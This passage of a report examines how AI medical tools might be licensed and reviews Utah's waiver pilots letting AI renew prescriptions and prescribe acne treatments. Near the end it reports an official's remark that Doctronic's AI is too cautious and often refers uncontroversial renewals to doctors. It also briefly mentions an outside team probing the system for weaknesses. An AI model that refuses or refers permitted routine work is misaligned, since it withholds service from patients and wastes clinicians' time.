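State medical boards know how to investigate complaints about surgeons, but most have had little reason to learn how to test a language model. If each of the 50 boards tested models separately, they would also duplicate one another's work. Bressman and colleagues therefore propose that the FDA do the technical assessment and expert health systems run the pilots.

The Cicero bill creates a new state office instead. Four of the nine advisers would be licensed health professionals, four would have expertise in fields such as AI, patient safety or health administration, and one would represent the public. A small state might still struggle to assess a complicated system in 90 days, and the automatic temporary license would then expose patients to a system the state had not finished assessing. States could also recognise each other's licenses, which would save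 effort but let a company apply first in the state with the easiest examination. The bill makes an exception for states whose rules protect patients materially less, but a regulator would have to prove the difference.

Another approach is to license the organization that uses the tool, as American law does with clinical laboratories. Federal rules require a laboratory to establish the accuracy of any test it designs before using it. Outside programs also send laboratories samples several times a year without telling them what the samples contain. A hospital could be licensed to use AI in the same way. It would have to validate each new use before relying on it, and an outside body would regularly send it cases with known answers.

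This would test the nurses and the model together, where they work. It would also let a hospital begin a new use without waiting for the developer or a national board. But the laboratory rules mainly check that a test measures what it should, not whether it helps patients. Many small hospitals might also fail to qualify, and would then depend on larger ones or on finished products.

### Whom does a license protect?

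Economists have long suspected that licensing protects the people who hold licenses. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that doctors had used it to limit their numbers and raise their incomes, and he favored abolishing medical licenses. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers without a license. A 2015 White House report concluded that most research did not find that licensing improved quality or safety, though it noted that quality is hard to measure.

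But a study of early 20th-century midwives by Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing laws reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had no formal training, and patients couldn't easily tell who was competent. Patients who use medical chatbots are now in a somewhat similar position, since they can't judge the competence behind a fluent answer.

Boards can also use their power against outsiders. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members had to be practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. Doctors who decided whether AI may compete with them would have the same conflict of interest, and it is reasonable to consider that when reading the AMA's refusal of licenses. The conflict doesn't make the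 refusal wrong, because the AMA's point about who can be disciplined would hold no matter who made it.

The Cicero bill states that oversight should not serve the economic interests of existing professions. Nonalgorithmic replies that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance provisions plainly serve the interests of AI companies. Both are right. The bill would replace the professions' influence with that of AI companies, and its single public member would have little weight between them.

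Licensing AI could also protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors. Examinations and pilots cost much the same whether a model serves a million patients or a few hundred. A large developer could spread that cost over many patients, while a small team with a tool for a rare childhood disease might never recover it. Doctors prescribe off-label for children with rare diseases partly because no company will pay for the trials, and an expensive license would create the same problem for AI tools.

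### Fields without a licensed profession

Medicine has boards, examinations and a standard of care that AI licensing can use, but hiring has none of these. A manager needs no license to reject a candidate, so an employer that asks a chat model to rank applicants isn't delegating a licensed person's work.

The examination would also be hard to write. Doctors usually agree on which of two patients needs care more urgently, and can find out later whether they were right. Employers learn how the people they hired performed, but almost never how the rejected applicants would have done. A model could therefore match past hiring decisions perfectly and still turn away the best applicants.

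The law on hiring therefore regulates the decision instead of the decision-maker. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not use a diploma requirement or general tests that disproportionately excluded Black applicants unless they were related to the job. The principle applies to a chat model as well as a written test, but an applicant can rely on it only after she has been rejected, and only if she finds out how the employer chose.

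Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools before using them. The audit compares how often applicants of each sex and ethnic group pass, but it doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues found audits on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers, partly because the law lets employers decide whether their own tools are covered.

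American public schools generally require teachers to hold a state license, while university lecturers and private tutors usually don't need one. A teacher's license is little help in deciding whether she should let a chat model mark essays, and the student can't choose another marker. But most public school districts have an elected board, which can refuse a use on behalf of families. The small hospital may have no body that can do this for its patients.

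The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses will apply to an employer or a school whether or not anyone there holds a license. In employment and education, the organization that chooses the use has to do the testing and accept the accountability that a profession would otherwise share.

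## What have Utah's AI prescribing trials shown?

A Utah state office can agree not to enforce particular rules against a named company for a limited time, but the state has not licensed any AI system. Under such agreements, software has handled prescription renewals for Utah residents since January 2026 and has written new prescriptions for acne since October.

### How the waiver works

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's commerce department in 2024. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), amended in 2026, lets a company apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement" to use an AI system despite a rule that would otherwise prevent it. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that consumers may benefit substantially, and that the scale of the test suits the risk. The agreement must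 set limits on the use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting duties.

The office can't grant a waiver alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must sign too. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office may end an agreement at any time, for any reason. The waived rule still applies to everyone else, and a state waiver doesn't affect federal law.

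The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but was signed in October 2025. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, signed it, but nobody signed for the state's medical board.

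The division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal she left to the AI, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient. This second promise doesn't quite match the office's FAQ page, which describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". An injured patient can still sue, because the agreement doesn't change legal remedies.

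### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The AI may extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose.

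A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photo of the label or bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Under the 2025 agreement, doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. After that, they would check only 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy pills are little evidence of how well the AI renews blood thinners.

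Doctronic must report monthly how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. According to the FAQ page, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or self-insure, before enrolling a patient. The main terms of the 2025 agreement require adequate "financial resources" but don't mention insurance, so the state may have added the insurance requirement later.

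Some problems became known only after launch. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office called for removing the malpractice clause and ending the cap for renewals. It also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list, and the drug has since been removed. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

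The software also lacks information, because the pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected but not her laboratory results or her doctor's notes. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) notes that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. The office accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. But the office decided against requiring access to health records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs without full records. Instead, Doctronic would recommend that patients share their records or accept a free video visit, and would record the reason if they declined.

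### The published results

Before the pilot, the main evidence was a study by Doctronic's own scientists that compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These are good results for diagnosing new complaints, but a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, co-author of the licensing proposal discussed earlier, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

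About three months after the launch, the office wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the AI had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to patients from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards kept the risk to ordinary users low. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

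Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is a fair standard because doctors do disagree about refills, but it is a low one if they disagree often. Neither the slides nor the update gives a percentage.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, a New York company, launched its pilot on October 5, 2026. It goes further than Doctronic's because the AI assesses new patients and chooses their treatment. Adults pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

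The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. The system must block or refer people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, a problem the state had to correct later in Doctronic's case.

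The table compares the two pilots with Legion Health's, in which an AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. Legion's figures come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors check before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
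| Doctors check afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | 10% a month, plus every side effect or referral |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the 2025 agreement | Over 98%, then 99% | 95% |

Nolla also needs written approval from the state and no serious adverse events before it can move to the next stage. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so Nolla can't reach the third before the last days of December 2026. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

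### The medical board objects

Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news. The company had promised in its proposal to share results with the board. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. Smith gives the example of a patient on blood thinners who develops a stomach ulcer.

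Steinagel and Boyd refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that the program already met the standard of care because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

The state's answer was sound for the first phase, since a doctor who approves every renewal can block a bad one. But the pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop approving each renewal, and the board's letter was about refills without their judgment. The state's decision to leave the board out before the launch was harder to defend. Perrone reports that a five-member panel of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program.

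The objection had some effect. The May memo took up concerns that board members had raised about particular drugs. The board still has no veto, but it now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office, and Boyd told KSL that board members were involved in developing Nolla's pilot.

### Is it a doctor or a device?

Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that this kind of software is a medical device under the FDA's guidance. The exemption for decision support could hardly cover renewals that go to a pharmacy without a professional's review. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the waiver law, described the principle as "doctor, not device", according to TechBuzz News (2026).

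Renewing a prescription may well be the practice of medicine, but the software that does it could still be a medical device, in which case Utah's waiver can't replace FDA clearance. Boyd's office says its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's powers, but that doesn't settle whether Doctronic needs clearance. The company's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought it.

The FDA had not publicly acted against the pilot by July. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency was committed to encouraging innovation and had not authorized any AI chatbots, apparently not counting UpDoc. Bressman takes the pending Healthy Technology Act as a sign that current law doesn't clearly allow AI prescribing.

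Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. In Utah, the office has approved two pilots besides Legion's, one for refills and one for physical therapy exercises. In its slides, the office asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

### What staged review can prove

Agreement with doctors is the main test for advancing, but a high agreement rate can hide missed refusals. If doctors approved 97 of every 100 renewals, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. It would pass a 95% threshold like Nolla's while missing all three cases that needed a refusal. Doctronic's monthly reports must give agreement on approvals and refusals separately, which would reveal this problem. Boyd says Doctronic's AI has been too cautious and often sends doctors uncontroversial cases. This is safer than approving too many renewals, but it saves doctors less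 time.

The doctors also review decisions the AI has already made, and a busy reviewer may go along with them. A harder test would have the doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer.

The early stages are also small. If the state judged Nolla on 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would still score 95% or better nearly one time in five. If 250 renewals in a drug group caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%.

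Later, the checks become less thorough as the AI becomes more independent. Suppose it handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000. A 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of that month's two errors, and about a 71% chance of including at least one over a year. Pharmacists and patients might notice some of the errors outside the sample.

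None of these checks measures whether patients do better. A doctor and the AI can agree on a renewal that harms the patient, and the harm may appear weeks later. The possible benefit is large. The state's memo cites an estimate linking failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic is due to report on health outcomes in later phases, but its agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group. The office acknowledges that people who choose an AI refill may differ from those who see a doctor. Utah could offer the service at first to a randomly chosen half of applicants, and compare how many in each half keep taking their medicine or end up in hospital.

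Much of the data also comes from the companies. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the state's audits rely on the reporting required by each agreement. Doctronic must report only harm it knows about, and a patient admitted to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company that renewed her blood thinner. The office says it verifies the key figures, and it has begun an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot. Checking the company's logs will show whether it counted correctly, but finding unreported harm would probably require hospital records.

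Even a very good result would support only the use the state tested. The waiver doesn't cover the general health chatbot on Doctronic's website, which had handled more than 14 million conversations by the time the company applied. A patient could renew a blood pressure pill under state supervision and then ask the chatbot about chest pain outside that supervision. Nolla hopes to treat patients aged 13 and older and sees promise in urinary infections and flu, but it would need the state's written agreement for each new use. The office has so far excluded emergency care from the pilots, so they provide no evidence about using a chat model to rank patients in a hospital waiting room.
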